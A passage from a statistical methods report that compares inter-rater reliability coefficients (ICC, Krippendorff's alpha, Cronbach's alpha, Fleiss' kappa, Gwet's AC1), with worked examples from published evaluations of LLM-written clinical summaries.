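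The paper attributes this contrast partly to prevalence. Most answers were "yes", especially on layout, which can lower kappa even when raters seldom disagree. But if the ICC is for the mean of all 31 clinicians, the ICC for one clinician is 0.36, the same as the median kappa. For the content questions alone, the same conversion reduces the ICC from 0.908 to 0.24. Fleiss' kappa for whether the content was correct was also 0.24 (own calculations).

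The comparison is fair because the squared difference between two yes-or-no scores equals the nominal distance, so a single-rater ICC and a kappa measure nearly the same thing. Prevalence may have lowered both values, but averaging alone can explain the difference between them.

The clinicians' overall ratings had an ICC of 0.776. Deschepper and colleagues suggest that the clinicians had similar overall impressions but interpreted individual questions differently. However, when converted to a single clinician, the reliability of the overall rating is only 0.10, lower than for the content questions (own calculation). One clinician's overall rating would therefore be a very poor guide to which of the 30 summaries were better. One model wrote all of them from the same prompt, so they may not have differed much in quality.

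The same ICC value can also have quite different meanings in studies with the same number of raters. In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026), three rheumatologists scored 140 consent texts, half written by a language model and half by physicians, on 13 items. In *A two-stage workflow for vitiligo diagnosis* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), three dermatologists scored 30 model-written reports on patients with vitiligo or similar skin conditions. Both studies used a two-way random-effects ICC for agreement, but the consent study reports the reliability of the three raters' mean score, ICC(2,3), and the vitiligo study reports the reliability of a single rater's score, ICC(2,1).

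The consent study and the vitiligo study each have an ICC of 0.74 for one attribute. In the consent study, this is the reliability of the raters' mean, and it corresponds to 0.49 for a single rheumatologist. In the vitiligo study, it is the reliability of a single dermatologist, and it corresponds to 0.90 for the mean of all three. Across all attributes, the consent study's ICCs of 0.53 to 0.98 become 0.27 to 0.94 for one rater, while the vitiligo study's 0.71 to 0.80 become 0.88 to 0.92 for the mean of three (own calculations).

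Xie and colleagues set 0.70 as the threshold for good reliability, and nine of their 13 items met it. For one rheumatologist, this threshold is equivalent to a reliability of 0.44. If they had required 0.70 from a single rater, three items would have passed (own calculations). Their threshold is still defensible because they compared the two kinds of text using all three rheumatologists' scores, but it would not support having one rheumatologist review the model's drafts.

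In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2026), three reviewers rated 900 answers to questions about an oral cancer guideline. The reported ICCs, which are also for the mean of the three reviewers' ratings, are 0.959 for accuracy, 0.968 for comprehensiveness and 0.737 for clarity. For a single reviewer, they fall to 0.89, 0.91 and 0.48 (own calculations). One reviewer would be enough to score accuracy or comprehensiveness for many purposes, but not clarity, although the paper also describes agreement on clarity as good.

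When a study does not average over raters, the coefficients can be almost identical. *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* reports both an ICC and Cohen's kappa between two groups of evaluators, who scored AI-written clinical notes on nine attributes. The two coefficients are equal to two decimals for seven of the nine, including accuracy (0.28) and thoroughness (0.35). If the ICCs had been for the mean of the two groups, the ICC for thoroughness would have been about 0.52 (own calculation), while kappa would still have been 0.35.

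## Differences in severity, rating scales and missing ratings

Averaging explains most of the gap for accuracy in the PDSQI-9 study, but coefficients can also differ when they all measure the reliability of a single rater's scores. Suppose rater A gives four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4, and rater B gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first column of values below shows the coefficients for these ratings. The second shows them if rater B gives 2, 1, 4 and 3 instead, so the raters still differ by one point on every summary but not always in the same direction (all values were calculated for this report).

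| Coefficient | B gives 2, 3, 4, 5 | B gives 2, 1, 4, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha, raters as columns | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| ICC(3,1) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| ICC(1,1) | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, nominal | −0.12 | −0.17 |

### Severity

In the first case, rater B is one point more lenient and the raters differ in no other way. The residual mean square (EMS) is therefore 0, and the two coefficients that ignore severity reach 1.00. The mean squares between summaries (BMS) and between raters (JMS) are 3.33 and 2.00, so

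$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{3.33}{3.33 + 2 \times 2.00/4} = 0.77$$

Interval Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − 0.50/1.71 = 0.71, where 0.50 is the mean square within summaries and 1.71 is the variance of all eight scores. About half of the difference from ICC(2,1) arises because Krippendorff's alpha ignores which rater gave which score, and the rest comes from small-sample bias.

In the second case, ICC(3,1) drops from 1.00 to 0.60, but interval Krippendorff's alpha drops only from 0.71 to 0.65, so alpha is nearly the same whether the raters differ by a constant amount or irregularly.

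Differences in severity and averaging both contribute to the gap between Krippendorff's alpha (0.15) and Cronbach's alpha (0.91) in the six-by-four example. Ignoring differences in severity, while still measuring the reliability of a single rater, raises the value from 0.15 to 0.71, which is ICC(3,1). Averaging over four raters then raises it to 0.91. With the steps in this order, severity accounts for 0.57 of the total gap of 0.76, including about 0.02 from small-sample bias, and averaging accounts for 0.19.

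How much of the gap we attribute to severity depends on the order of the two steps. If we average first, the coefficient rises from 0.15 to 0.41 by the Spearman-Brown formula, and ignoring severity adds the remaining 0.50. Each step looks larger when it comes first because the coefficient has more room to rise. Severity accounts for about two thirds of the gap if we average first and three quarters if we ignore severity first (own calculations). In the PDSQI-9 accuracy ratings, it could explain a tenth at most.

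Readers of a published study can often check whether raters differ in severity by converting ICC(3,*k*) to a single rater and comparing it with interval Krippendorff's alpha. If the converted ICC is much higher than alpha, as it was for the lenient judge Mixtral 8x22B in the follow-up to the PDSQI-9 study, the raters probably differ in severity.

### Nominal, ordinal and interval scores

Nominal Krippendorff's alpha is −0.12 in the first case. The raters never give a summary the same score, so the observed disagreement is 1. Of the 28 pairs in the pool of eight scores, 25 differ, so the expected disagreement is 0.89, and alpha is 1 − 1/0.89 = −0.12. The negative value means that agreement is worse than chance, even though the two raters put the summaries in the same order with the same distances between them. *Rating Roulette* (2025) explains that, with nominal distances, Krippendorff's alpha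 is in effect a chance-corrected rate of exact agreement.

Nominal distances count a near miss as a full disagreement, and this problem tends to grow with the number of points on the scale because near misses become more common. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016), four pathologists graded 50 breast cancer samples. For the intensity of estrogen staining, which had four levels, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.62 with nominal distances and 0.74 with ordinal ones. For a measure of cell growth with ten levels, it was 0.20 and 0.81.

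Nominal distances suit unordered labels, such as the type of error in a summary. For yes-or-no questions, the choice of distance function makes no difference, because there is only one possible distance between two different answers.

Interval distances require equal steps between adjacent scores. The steps are equal if a rubric deducts one point for each missing fact and all the facts matter equally, but not if 1 means a dangerous mistake and the scores from 2 to 5 describe increasingly polished prose. Most five-point rubrics guarantee only the order of the scores, so ordinal distances suit them better. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI-assisted peer review, uses ordinal distances to compare the scores of human reviewers and language models, while *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* assumes equal steps between scores from 1 to 5.

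*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a paper on human-computer interaction research, argues that ordinal scores contain no information about the distances between them and that averaging cannot add any. Suppose one model's two summaries score 3 and 5 and another's both score 4. The averages are equal, but if going from 4 to 5 takes more improvement than going from 3 to 4, the first model's summaries are better on average.

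This is a good reason to be careful with averages, but an evaluator who publishes average scores has already treated the steps as equal, so the interval version describes the reliability of the scores as used. The two versions often give similar values. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), where a panel of language models scored political positions, the ordinal value was 0.87 and the interval value was essentially the same. Calculating both takes little effort, and a large difference would show that the result depends on the assumed spacing.

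### Ordinal scores in ICCs and Cronbach's alpha

The usual ICCs and Cronbach's alpha have no ordinal version. They are calculated from averages and squared deviations, so they always treat the steps between ratings as equal. The number of points on the scale can also matter, so *Horizontal equity and mental health care*, a study of how urgently clinicians thought patients needed treatment, reports ICCs for both a three-point and a five-point scale.

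A single ICC also assumes that the error variance is the same for every summary. Bobak, Barr and O'Malley (2018), in *Estimation of an inter-rater intra-class correlation coefficient that overcomes common assumption violations*, note that health researchers rarely consider this assumption or the assumption that scores are normally distributed. They propose a Bayesian model in which the error variance can change along the scale.

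On a five-point scale, the error variance must change near the ends. If a summary's scores average 3, their variance can be as high as 4, but if they average 4.9, it can't exceed 0.39 (own calculation). A single ICC for a mixture of excellent and mediocre summaries therefore doesn't exactly describe the reliability of the ratings for either group.

Ordinal models drop the assumption of equal steps. One of them, the many-facet Rasch model, comes from educational testing. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends it for benchmarks on which judges give scores. Rearranged for two neighbouring scores, *j* − 1 and *j*, the model is

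$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score } j)}{P(\text{score } j-1)} = \theta - \delta - c_r - \tau_j$$

For summaries, $\theta$ would be the ability of the model that wrote the summary, $\delta$ the difficulty of the source text, $c_r$ the severity of rater *r*, and $\tau_j$ the threshold for reaching score *j*. The data determine the thresholds, so reaching a 5 from a 4 may be much harder than reaching a 4 from a 3. If one rater is one unit more severe than another, the more severe rater's odds of giving the higher score are 2.7 times lower at every step (own calculation).

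The model estimates each judge's severity separately, so a summariser does not gain from having a lenient judge. The judges do not all have to score the same summaries, as long as there is enough overlap to compare the judges.

The fitted model can also show problems that a reliability coefficient would not. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies Rasch models to language models' ratings of comments. It compares the severity of nine language models with that of human raters and examines whether the language models' ratings change with the order of the questions or the identity of the comment's target.

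*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* warns that treating ordinal scores as interval data can reverse the apparent direction of an effect, and that collecting more data does not help. Two evaluations that checked for such reversals found none in their main results. *RbtAct* (2026) reanalysed human ratings of AI-written review feedback with ordinal methods, and its main conclusions held. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling, ordinal models supported the direction of the differences in the ordinary scores.

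In simulations by Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, ordinal mixed-effects models detected small differences between text-generating systems better than models that treat ratings as interval data, especially when the ratings varied a lot.

An ordinal model can also provide an ICC. It assumes that each rater forms a continuous impression of a summary and then converts it into a score from 1 to 5, and the ICC describes the impressions. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2025), in *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability*, suggest that such ICCs could be easier to compare between studies with five-point and seven-point scales. But they point out that an average of several raters' scores stays on the original scale. An ICC for the impressions therefore doesn't measure the reliability of the average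 score that an evaluator publishes.

### Dropping incomplete summaries

The usual formulas for ICCs and Cronbach's alpha need a complete table, so evaluators often drop every summary that is missing even one rater's score, and some software does this automatically. *ICCDesign* (2026), which presents an R package for planning and analysing reliability studies, lists this as a limitation and refers users with many missing values to the package irrNA.

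Dropping every summary with a missing rating can discard a lot of data, even when few ratings are missing. If five raters each miss a random 10% of the summaries, 41% of the summaries will be incomplete (own calculation). In *Horizontal equity and mental health care*, only 28 of 840 individual ratings were missing, but they affected 12 patient referrals. Dropping those referrals would also discard their other ratings.

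Krippendorff's alpha uses every summary with at least two scores. In Krippendorff's main example, seven of the 48 ratings are missing. One of the 12 units has a single score, which can't be compared with anything, so the calculation uses the other 11. Interval alpha is 0.85. If we also drop the three other incomplete units, it falls to 0.68, and nominal alpha falls from 0.74 to 0.65 (own calculations). The observers agreed perfectly on those three units, one of which had the only 5s in the data.

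Zapf and colleagues tested both approaches on simulated categorical ratings of 100 subjects. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha from all usable ratings and Fleiss' kappa from only the subjects with no missing ratings. The two coefficients are almost identical when the data are complete. With a random 10% of ratings missing, both were accurate to within 1%. With half missing, Krippendorff's alpha was still accurate, but Fleiss' kappa was about 25% too low on average.

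Random gaps should not make the remaining rows unrepresentative, so the more likely cause is that hardly any rows remained. With five raters and half the ratings missing, only about three of the 100 subjects would have a full set (own calculation). Evaluators who drop a few summaries at random should therefore mainly expect a less precise estimate.

Krippendorff's alpha uses all available pairs of ratings, but differences in severity still affect it, so it can't show how consistently the raters would order the summaries.

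### ICCs for incomplete designs

In many studies, some ratings are missing by design. Ten Hove and colleagues use data from a study of 29 trainee clinicians, each rated by two people from a pool of six. Dropping trainees with incomplete ratings would leave no data, because nobody was rated by all six. *Development and evaluation of a subjective measurement of geographical hardness-to-reach* also had incomplete ratings, because its 25 data collectors rated different, partly overlapping sets of villages. It used ICCs from a two-way random-effects model.

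For such data, ten Hove and colleagues define a consistency ICC for average scores that counts part of the variance in severity as error:

$$\text{ICC}(Q,\hat{k}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{summary}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{summary}} + q\,\sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}/\hat{k}}$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is the harmonic mean number of raters per summary, which is 1 divided by the average of $1/k_s$, where $k_s$ is the number of raters who scored summary *s*. If half the summaries have two raters and half have six, the ordinary mean is four but the harmonic mean is three. The harmonic mean is appropriate because averaging a summary's ratings divides its error variance by $k_s$, so summaries with fewer raters contribute more error.

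The other new quantity, *q*, measures how little the raters overlap:

$$q = \frac{1}{\hat{k}} - \text{average of } \frac{k_{s,s'}}{k_s\,k_{s'}}$$

The average runs over all pairs of summaries, and $k_{s,s'}$ is the number of raters that two summaries share. If the same raters score everything, *q* is 0, severity drops out of the formula and the result is the ordinary consistency ICC. If no two summaries share a rater, *q* is $1/\hat{k}$, its maximum, and the result is the agreement ICC. Ten Hove and colleagues call *q* the proportion of non-overlapping raters, but with two raters per summary *q* can't exceed 0.5.

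The hospital-call study had a similar design, with two residents from a pool of seven scoring each summary. Suppose the pairs were random and the variances were those of the six-by-four example: 2.56 for summaries, 5.24 for severity and 1.02 for the residual. Two summaries would share 0.57 residents on average, so *q* = 0.50 − 0.57/4 = 0.36, and

$$\text{ICC}(Q,2) = \frac{2.56}{2.56 + 0.36 \times 5.24 + 1.02/2} = 0.52$$

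If the same two residents had scored every summary, the consistency of their average would have been 0.83. The agreement ICC would be 0.45 in both designs (own calculations). When raters differ this much in severity, having the same people score all the summaries makes the ranking much more reliable.

For the trainee clinicians, rater severity varied much less. The variances were 6.40 between clinicians, 1.09 for severity and 1.44 for the residual, and *q* was 0.345. The average of two raters had a reliability of 0.85, compared with 0.83 for agreement. It would have been 0.90 if the same two raters had assessed everyone (calculated for this report).

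Estimating these variances requires a method that can handle missing ratings. Ten Hove and colleagues compared three methods in a simulation with pools of three to ten raters, two or three raters per subject, 30 or 200 subjects and up to 80% of ratings missing. They recommend maximum likelihood estimation of a random-effects model. It finds the variances that make the observed scores most probable. This calculation uses only the existing scores, so there is no need to drop any data or fill in missing scores.

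Maximum likelihood gave the least biased estimates overall and finished within seconds. A Bayesian version of the same model took about a minute and underestimated agreement when there were few subjects. A third method, which treats the raters as indicators of a common factor, overestimated consistency when 80% of the ratings were missing and could take hours.

For comparison, the researchers also used a one-way ICC, which estimated agreement accurately but underestimated consistency. Interval Krippendorff's alpha is nearly the same as a one-way ICC, so it should behave similarly (own inference). In these simulations, the variance in severity never exceeded the residual variance. But in the six-by-four example, where it is five times as large, the one-way ICC is 0.17, well below the agreement ICC of 0.29.

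The recommended method was tested on continuous simulated scores, so its accuracy with five-point ratings is less certain. It also assumes that the raters are interchangeable. A follow-up simulation, in which one rater scored every subject and the others scored only some, gave similar results. However, ten Hove and colleagues exclude designs in which that one rater is an expert. The same objection would apply to an LLM judge that scores every summary while people score a sample.

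Finally, whether a rating is missing must not depend on the score the rater would have given. Randomly assigning summaries to raters guarantees this. If raters skip the summaries they find hardest to judge, the estimates may be biased.

### The Synthesized ratings

Missing scores may explain why the Synthesized attribute in the PDSQI-9 study does not fit the pattern of the others. Its ICC was 0.611, its Krippendorff's alpha 0.308 and its Cronbach's alpha 0.666. The ICC and Cronbach's alpha should be equal, and Synthesized is the only attribute whose ICC, when converted to one physician (0.24), is below Krippendorff's alpha.

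The physicians scored Synthesized differently from the other attributes, first judging whether any synthesis was possible. They were unanimous on that question for 8.5% of the 117 summaries, or about ten. If physicians who thought synthesis impossible left the score blank, the table for Synthesized would have gaps that the other tables lack.

The three coefficients could then have been based on different summaries. Krippendorff's alpha would include any summary with two or more scores, but an ICC that drops incomplete rows would include only those that all five physicians had scored. The summaries used for Cronbach's alpha could differ from both sets, because some programs calculate the covariance between each pair of physicians from all the summaries that both scored. Converted to the reliability of a single physician's scores, the 0.666 becomes 0.29, close to the Krippendorff's alpha of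 0.308 (own calculation).

This explanation is an inference from the published values. A misprint could also account for the mismatch between the ICC and Cronbach's alpha. Missing ratings could not explain it if the physicians entered a default score instead of leaving a blank.

If the explanation is right, the missing ratings depended on the summary and on each physician's opinion of it, so they were not random. Maximum likelihood might not remove the resulting bias. It would be clearer to report separately whether the physicians agreed that synthesis was possible and, when they thought it was, how well they agreed on its quality.

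## Attributes on which nearly every summary scores the same

Intraclass correlations (ICCs), Krippendorff's alpha and Cronbach's alpha all fall when the summaries barely differ, because the raters' errors then account for a larger share of the variance. Statisticians call this restriction of range.

Evaluations of recent language models are prone to this problem because nearly everything the models write is easy to read. On an attribute such as comprehensibility, most summaries may score 5 and a few 4, so a single rater's error can be as large as any real difference between two summaries.

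### Two sets of 20 summaries

Suppose two raters score two sets of 20 summaries from 1 to 5. In each set, they give 18 summaries the same score. In the first set, all 18 score 5, while in the second, nine score 1 and nine score 5. For the other two summaries in each set, the first rater gives a 5 and a 4, and the second gives a 4 and a 5. Raw agreement, the share of summaries that get the same score from both raters, is therefore 90% in both sets (own calculation).

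| | 18 summaries score 5 | Nine score 1, nine score 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval | −0.03 | 0.99 |
| ICC(3,1) | −0.05 | 0.99 |
| Cronbach's alpha, raters as columns | −0.11 | 0.99 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.05 | 0.82 |

For Krippendorff's alpha, the observed disagreement is 0.10 in both sets, because two of the 20 pairs of scores in each are one point apart. The expected disagreement is 7.85 in the second set but only 0.097 in the first, where 38 of the 40 scores are 5. Alpha for the first set is just below zero because the expected disagreement is slightly less than the observed disagreement.

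The raters are equally precise in both sets. The residual mean square (EMS) is 0.053 in each, a typical error of just under a quarter of a point. The mean square between summaries (BMS) is 0.047 in the first set and 8.01 in the second.

The first set also contains very little information about the raters. If the first rater had given the first disputed summary a 4 instead of a 5, matching the second rater, Krippendorff's alpha would have been 0.65 instead of −0.03. If both raters had given all 20 summaries a 5, they would have agreed perfectly, but the coefficients would have been undefined because their formulas divide zero by zero in that case.

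Cronbach's alpha has the same problem when the columns are attributes. An attribute on which every summary scores 5 can't rise and fall with the others. Adding such an attribute to a three-attribute rubric with an alpha of 0.80 lowers alpha to 0.71 (own calculation).

### Near-uniform ratings in published studies

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* reports that, on the PDSQI-9 form, Comprehensible had the lowest reliability of the eight attributes, with an ICC of 0.500 for the mean of five physicians' scores and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.146. The median score was 5, and no summary received a 1. The researchers had tried to make the models write some incomprehensible summaries, but the models still produced coherent text.

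The other attributes mostly fit this explanation. The middle half of the scores for Cited ran from 1 to 5, and Cited had the highest Krippendorff's alpha, at 0.765. The four attributes whose middle half covered only one point had the four lowest alphas. However, Accurate had a higher alpha (0.394) than Comprehensible, even though the two had the same median and middle half. Some summaries may have been clearly inaccurate, which would add variance without moving the median, or the physicians may have found comprehensibility harder to judge. The paper does not give the variances needed to distinguish between these explanations.

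In the study of 30 Dutch discharge letters, Deschepper and colleagues used a prevalence index to measure how lopsided the 31 clinicians' yes-or-no answers were. The index is the absolute difference between the shares of "yes" and "no" answers, so it is 0 for an even split and 1 if every answer is the same. On layout, 88.4% of answers were "yes", which gives an index of 0.884 − 0.116 = 0.768. On content, the index was 0.550.

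The paper argues that lopsided answers lower kappa and inflate the ICC, but its results for the layout of individual sections suggest that the claim about the ICC is wrong. The "conclusion" section had the most "yes" answers, and the median share of clinicians giving the same answer was 100%, but its ICC was by far the lowest.

| Section (layout questions) | "Yes" answers | Overall index (own calculation) | Mean index of the items | ICC |
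|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 83.8% | 0.676 | 0.864 | 0.977 |
| Follow-up | 87.7% | 0.754 | 0.886 | 0.974 |
| Medication | 83.2% | 0.664 | 0.754 | 0.938 |
| Investigations | 94.3% | 0.886 | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| General | 90.3% | 0.806 | 0.824 | 0.904 |
| Hospital course | 93.2% | 0.864 | 0.875 | 0.915 |
| Conclusion | 97.8% | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.654 |

Lopsided answers can still produce a high ICC if the rarer answers fall on the same items. When every item leans towards "yes", the mean of the items' own indices equals the overall index. Items that lean towards "no" lower the overall index but not the mean, which ignores direction. The gap between the two is widest for medical history, so GPT-4o probably broke some layout rules there clearly enough for most clinicians to notice. There is no gap for the conclusion, so the few "no" answers were not concentrated on particular items.

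In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate how safely chatbots responded to simulated users. They chose Krippendorff's alpha partly because they considered it suitable when raters use some categories much more than others. Alpha was 0.77 for all five dimensions of safety together but varied between dimensions, which they attribute to differences in how common each category was. For example, "high potential for harm" made up 1.5% of the ratings for detecting risk and 54% for confirming it.

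### The dispute over chance correction

Statisticians disagree about whether a reliability coefficient is flawed if it falls near zero when raters almost always give the same score. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this problem for Cohen's kappa in 1990, and it became known as the kappa paradox. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) notes that complaints about Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha have increased since 2013, although they remain the two dominant coefficients.

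In *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models* (Buhr, Seifen and colleagues, 2025), three ear, nose and throat consultants read 170 recommendations for patients, some written by doctors and some by language models, and judged whether each would influence their own opinion. They were unanimous for 91.7% of the recommendations, but Fleiss' kappa was −0.028. The paper attributes the low kappa to the uniformity of the answers.

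The published figures are possible only if 14 of the 510 answers were "yes", each for a different recommendation (own calculation), so whenever one consultant answered "yes", the other two answered "no".

Fleiss' kappa and its rival AC1 both compare the observed agreement between pairs of raters, $P_o$, with an estimate of chance agreement, $P_e$:

$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

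For Fleiss' kappa, $P_e$ is the probability that two answers drawn from the pool match. With so few "yes" answers, $P_e$ is 94.7%, slightly more than the observed agreement of 94.5%.

Gwet introduced AC1 in *Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) as a more stable alternative. For two categories, its estimate of chance agreement is

$$P_e = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{1/4}$$

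where $\pi$ is the share of "yes" answers. Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, explain the two parts. The fraction on the right estimates how often raters guess, on the assumption that answers are more evenly split when the task is hard. The half is the probability that two guesses match. For the question about influence, the formula treats 10.7% of answers as guesses, so chance agreement is only 5.3%.

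| Question | Unanimous | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a doctor or a model write this? | 94.7% | 0.906 | 0.94 |
| Could it harm the patient? | 63.5% | 0.419 | 0.58 |
| Would it influence your opinion? | 91.7% | −0.028 | 0.94 |

AC1 is the same for the first and last questions, although the consultants could reliably tell doctors from models on the first and never agreed on which recommendations would influence them on the last. The uniform answers to the last question explain why raw agreement was so high, but they are only part of the reason for the low kappa. If kappa had been 0.5, any given colleague would also have answered "yes" about half the time that one consultant did. The 14 "yes" answers gave colleagues 28 opportunities to agree, and none did (own calculation). The last question also asks about the consultants themselves, so there is little reason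 to expect them to agree.

AC2 extends AC1 to ordered scores by giving partial credit when raters' scores are close. In the two sets of 20 summaries, AC1 is 0.90 and 0.88, while AC2, with penalties proportional to the squared difference between scores, is 0.99 for both (own calculations). *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?* (Quarfoot and Levine, 2016) favours AC2 and the Brennan-Prediger kappa because the distribution of scores affects them less. The Brennan-Prediger kappa calculates chance agreement from the number of categories.

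Krippendorff denies that there is a paradox. *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients* (Gwet, 2013) quotes his example of two doctors who use the same test for a rare disease on 1,000 people. Each finds one case, but not the same one, so they agree on 998 people and Krippendorff's alpha is −0.0005. Krippendorff argues that nobody should trust a test that never led the doctors to agree on who was ill. More generally, he describes an alpha of 0 as the result when observers can't distinguish among the units they are rating.

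Gwet replies that a measure of agreement must be high when raters agree strongly, and that whether a test can detect a rare disease is a separate question that needs a different study. He adds that if the example were reversed, so that nearly everyone had the disease and each doctor found one healthy person, but not the same one, the coefficients would be just as low. He takes this as proof that the low values have little to do with the quality of the test. But Krippendorff's reasoning would also lead us to expect the same low value, because the doctors would have failed to agree on who was healthy.

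Adding two bad summaries to the first set of 20 shows the practical difference. Both raters either notice the problems and give these summaries a 2, or miss the problems and give a 5 (own calculations).

| Score for the two bad summaries | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha, interval | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 from both raters | 91% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 5 from both raters | 91% | −0.02 | 0.91 |

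Krippendorff's alpha depends on whether the raters can tell these summaries apart. Gwet's AC1 depends on how often they give the same score, corrected for guessing, so it is slightly higher when both raters miss the bad summaries. Gwet could fairly defend this on the grounds that two raters who make the same mistake do agree, and that the mistake is a problem of validity rather than reliability.

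Researchers who use ratings to find out which summaries are better need the first kind of coefficient. But if a hospital accepts any summary that scores at least 4, both raters would accept every summary in the first set of 20. The hospital would have no reason to worry about a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.03, provided the raters would also notice a bad summary.

A value near zero doesn't prove that the raters can't judge the attribute consistently. Two people who read none of the summaries and randomly gave 95% of them a 5 and the rest a 4 would agree on 90.5% of them on average (own calculation). So the first set of scores could have come from inattentive raters or from careful raters of excellent summaries. Likewise, two positive results are too few to show that the test in Krippendorff's example is worthless, though a doctor would be right not to rely on it yet.

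Krippendorff's *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* (2011) addresses this lack of evidence by proposing two measures of how much information a set of ratings contains about reliability. He intended these measures, which are comparable to the power of a statistical test, to accompany his alpha. Feng and Zhao object that alpha can be low despite high agreement, even when the data contain enough information by Krippendorff's own criteria. This is a problem if reliability means agreement, as they believe, but not if it means the ability to tell the rated items apart.

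Feng and Zhao also cite an experiment and a simulation in which AC1's estimate of chance agreement rose with the difficulty of the task, as they think it should, while the estimate from Krippendorff's alpha fell. This supports AC1's assumption about guessing for the tasks in those studies. The assumption is less plausible for a set of summaries in which half are excellent and half are obviously wrong. Raters could easily classify these as acceptable or not, but because of the even split, AC1 would estimate chance agreement as if every answer were a guess.

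AgreeStat also argues for AC1 on the grounds that, with two raters, some patterns of ratings leave kappa with a standard error above 0.3 no matter how many subjects are scored. This probably happens when the number of rare scores stays small as the sample grows. Another thousand summaries that all score 5 would provide almost no evidence about whether raters can recognise a 4, so a large standard error seems appropriate for a coefficient that measures this ability.

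### Deliberately varied summaries

Including deliberately flawed summaries, as in the PDSQI-9 study, widens the range of quality and raises reliability. The reliability of 0.43 for a single physician's accuracy scores corresponds to a ratio of summary variance to error variance of about 0.76. If the variance between summaries were half as large and the errors stayed the same, the ratio would be 0.38 and the reliability 0.27. The reliability of the mean of five physicians' scores would fall from 0.79 to 0.65 (own calculations). In practice the fall might be smaller, because raters have less room to disagree when most summaries score near the top of the scale.

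A moderate difference between good and bad summaries is enough to have this effect. If half the summaries score *d* points lower on average than the other half, the difference adds $d^2/4$ to the variance between summaries. If the variance within each half is 0.25, a difference of one point doubles the total variance (own calculation).

Mixing sources can unintentionally widen the range of scores. In the study by Buhr and colleagues, the consultants also scored medical adequacy from 1 to 6. For the real patients, the doctors' recommendations averaged 5.6 and those of the three models 3.4 to 4.0. The ICC for a single consultant was 0.65 over all recommendations. Without the differences between the four averages, it would be roughly 0.4 (estimated here from the published means and standard deviations). The lower value better indicates how reliably one consultant could rank recommendations from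 the same model.

An evaluator can check for this by calculating the coefficients separately for each source. In the PDSQI-9 study, GPT-4o wrote 100 of the 200 summaries, and two smaller models, which were given only instructions that encouraged mistakes, wrote the rest. Reliability for the GPT-4o summaries alone would probably still be higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers asked for errors in some of those too.

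## Confidence intervals

If an evaluator calculates a coefficient separately for each model, each value is based on fewer summaries and depends more on which ones happened to be in the study. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If evaluators repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The percentage that actually do contain it is the interval's coverage.

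Each imagined repetition of the study uses new summaries of the same kind, written by the same models from similar source texts. The interval therefore doesn't apply to models that were not in the study. For ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,*k*), as Shrout and Fleiss define them, the raters stay the same. For the one-way forms and for ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,*k*), the raters are new too, so the interval also reflects uncertainty from the choice of raters, which can make it much wider.

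Many researchers omit confidence intervals. Zapf and colleagues reviewed 52 articles that reported a kappa or Krippendorff's alpha in five leading epidemiology journals, and 18 gave no interval.

### Consistency and Cronbach's alpha

The interval for ICC(3,*k*) depends on the data only through the ratio $F_0$ = BMS/EMS, which is 11.03 in the six-by-four example.

Because ICC(3,*k*) is 1 − EMS/BMS, the ratio of the true values behind the two mean squares is $1/(1-\rho_k)$, where $\rho_k$ is the true reliability of the mean of *k* raters. If the scores are normally distributed, $F_0(1-\rho_k)$ follows an F distribution with *n* − 1 and (*n* − 1)(*k* − 1) degrees of freedom. Solving for $\rho_k$ at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles gives

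$$1-\frac{F_{0.975}}{F_0} \;\le\; \rho_k \;\le\; 1-\frac{F_{0.025}}{F_0}$$

With 5 and 15 degrees of freedom, the percentiles are 0.156 and 3.58, so the interval for ICC(3,4) runs from 1 − 3.58/11.03 = 0.68 to 1 − 0.156/11.03 = 0.99.

Leonard Feldt's interval for Cronbach's alpha, from 1965, is

$$1-(1-\hat{\alpha})\,F_{0.975} \;\le\; \alpha \;\le\; 1-(1-\hat{\alpha})\,F_{0.025}$$

where $\hat{\alpha}$ is the estimated Cronbach's alpha. When the columns are raters, $1-\hat{\alpha}$ equals EMS/BMS, which is $1/F_0$, so the two intervals are identical. Feldt also found that the method gives acceptable results for yes-or-no scores, according to Shrout and Fleiss.

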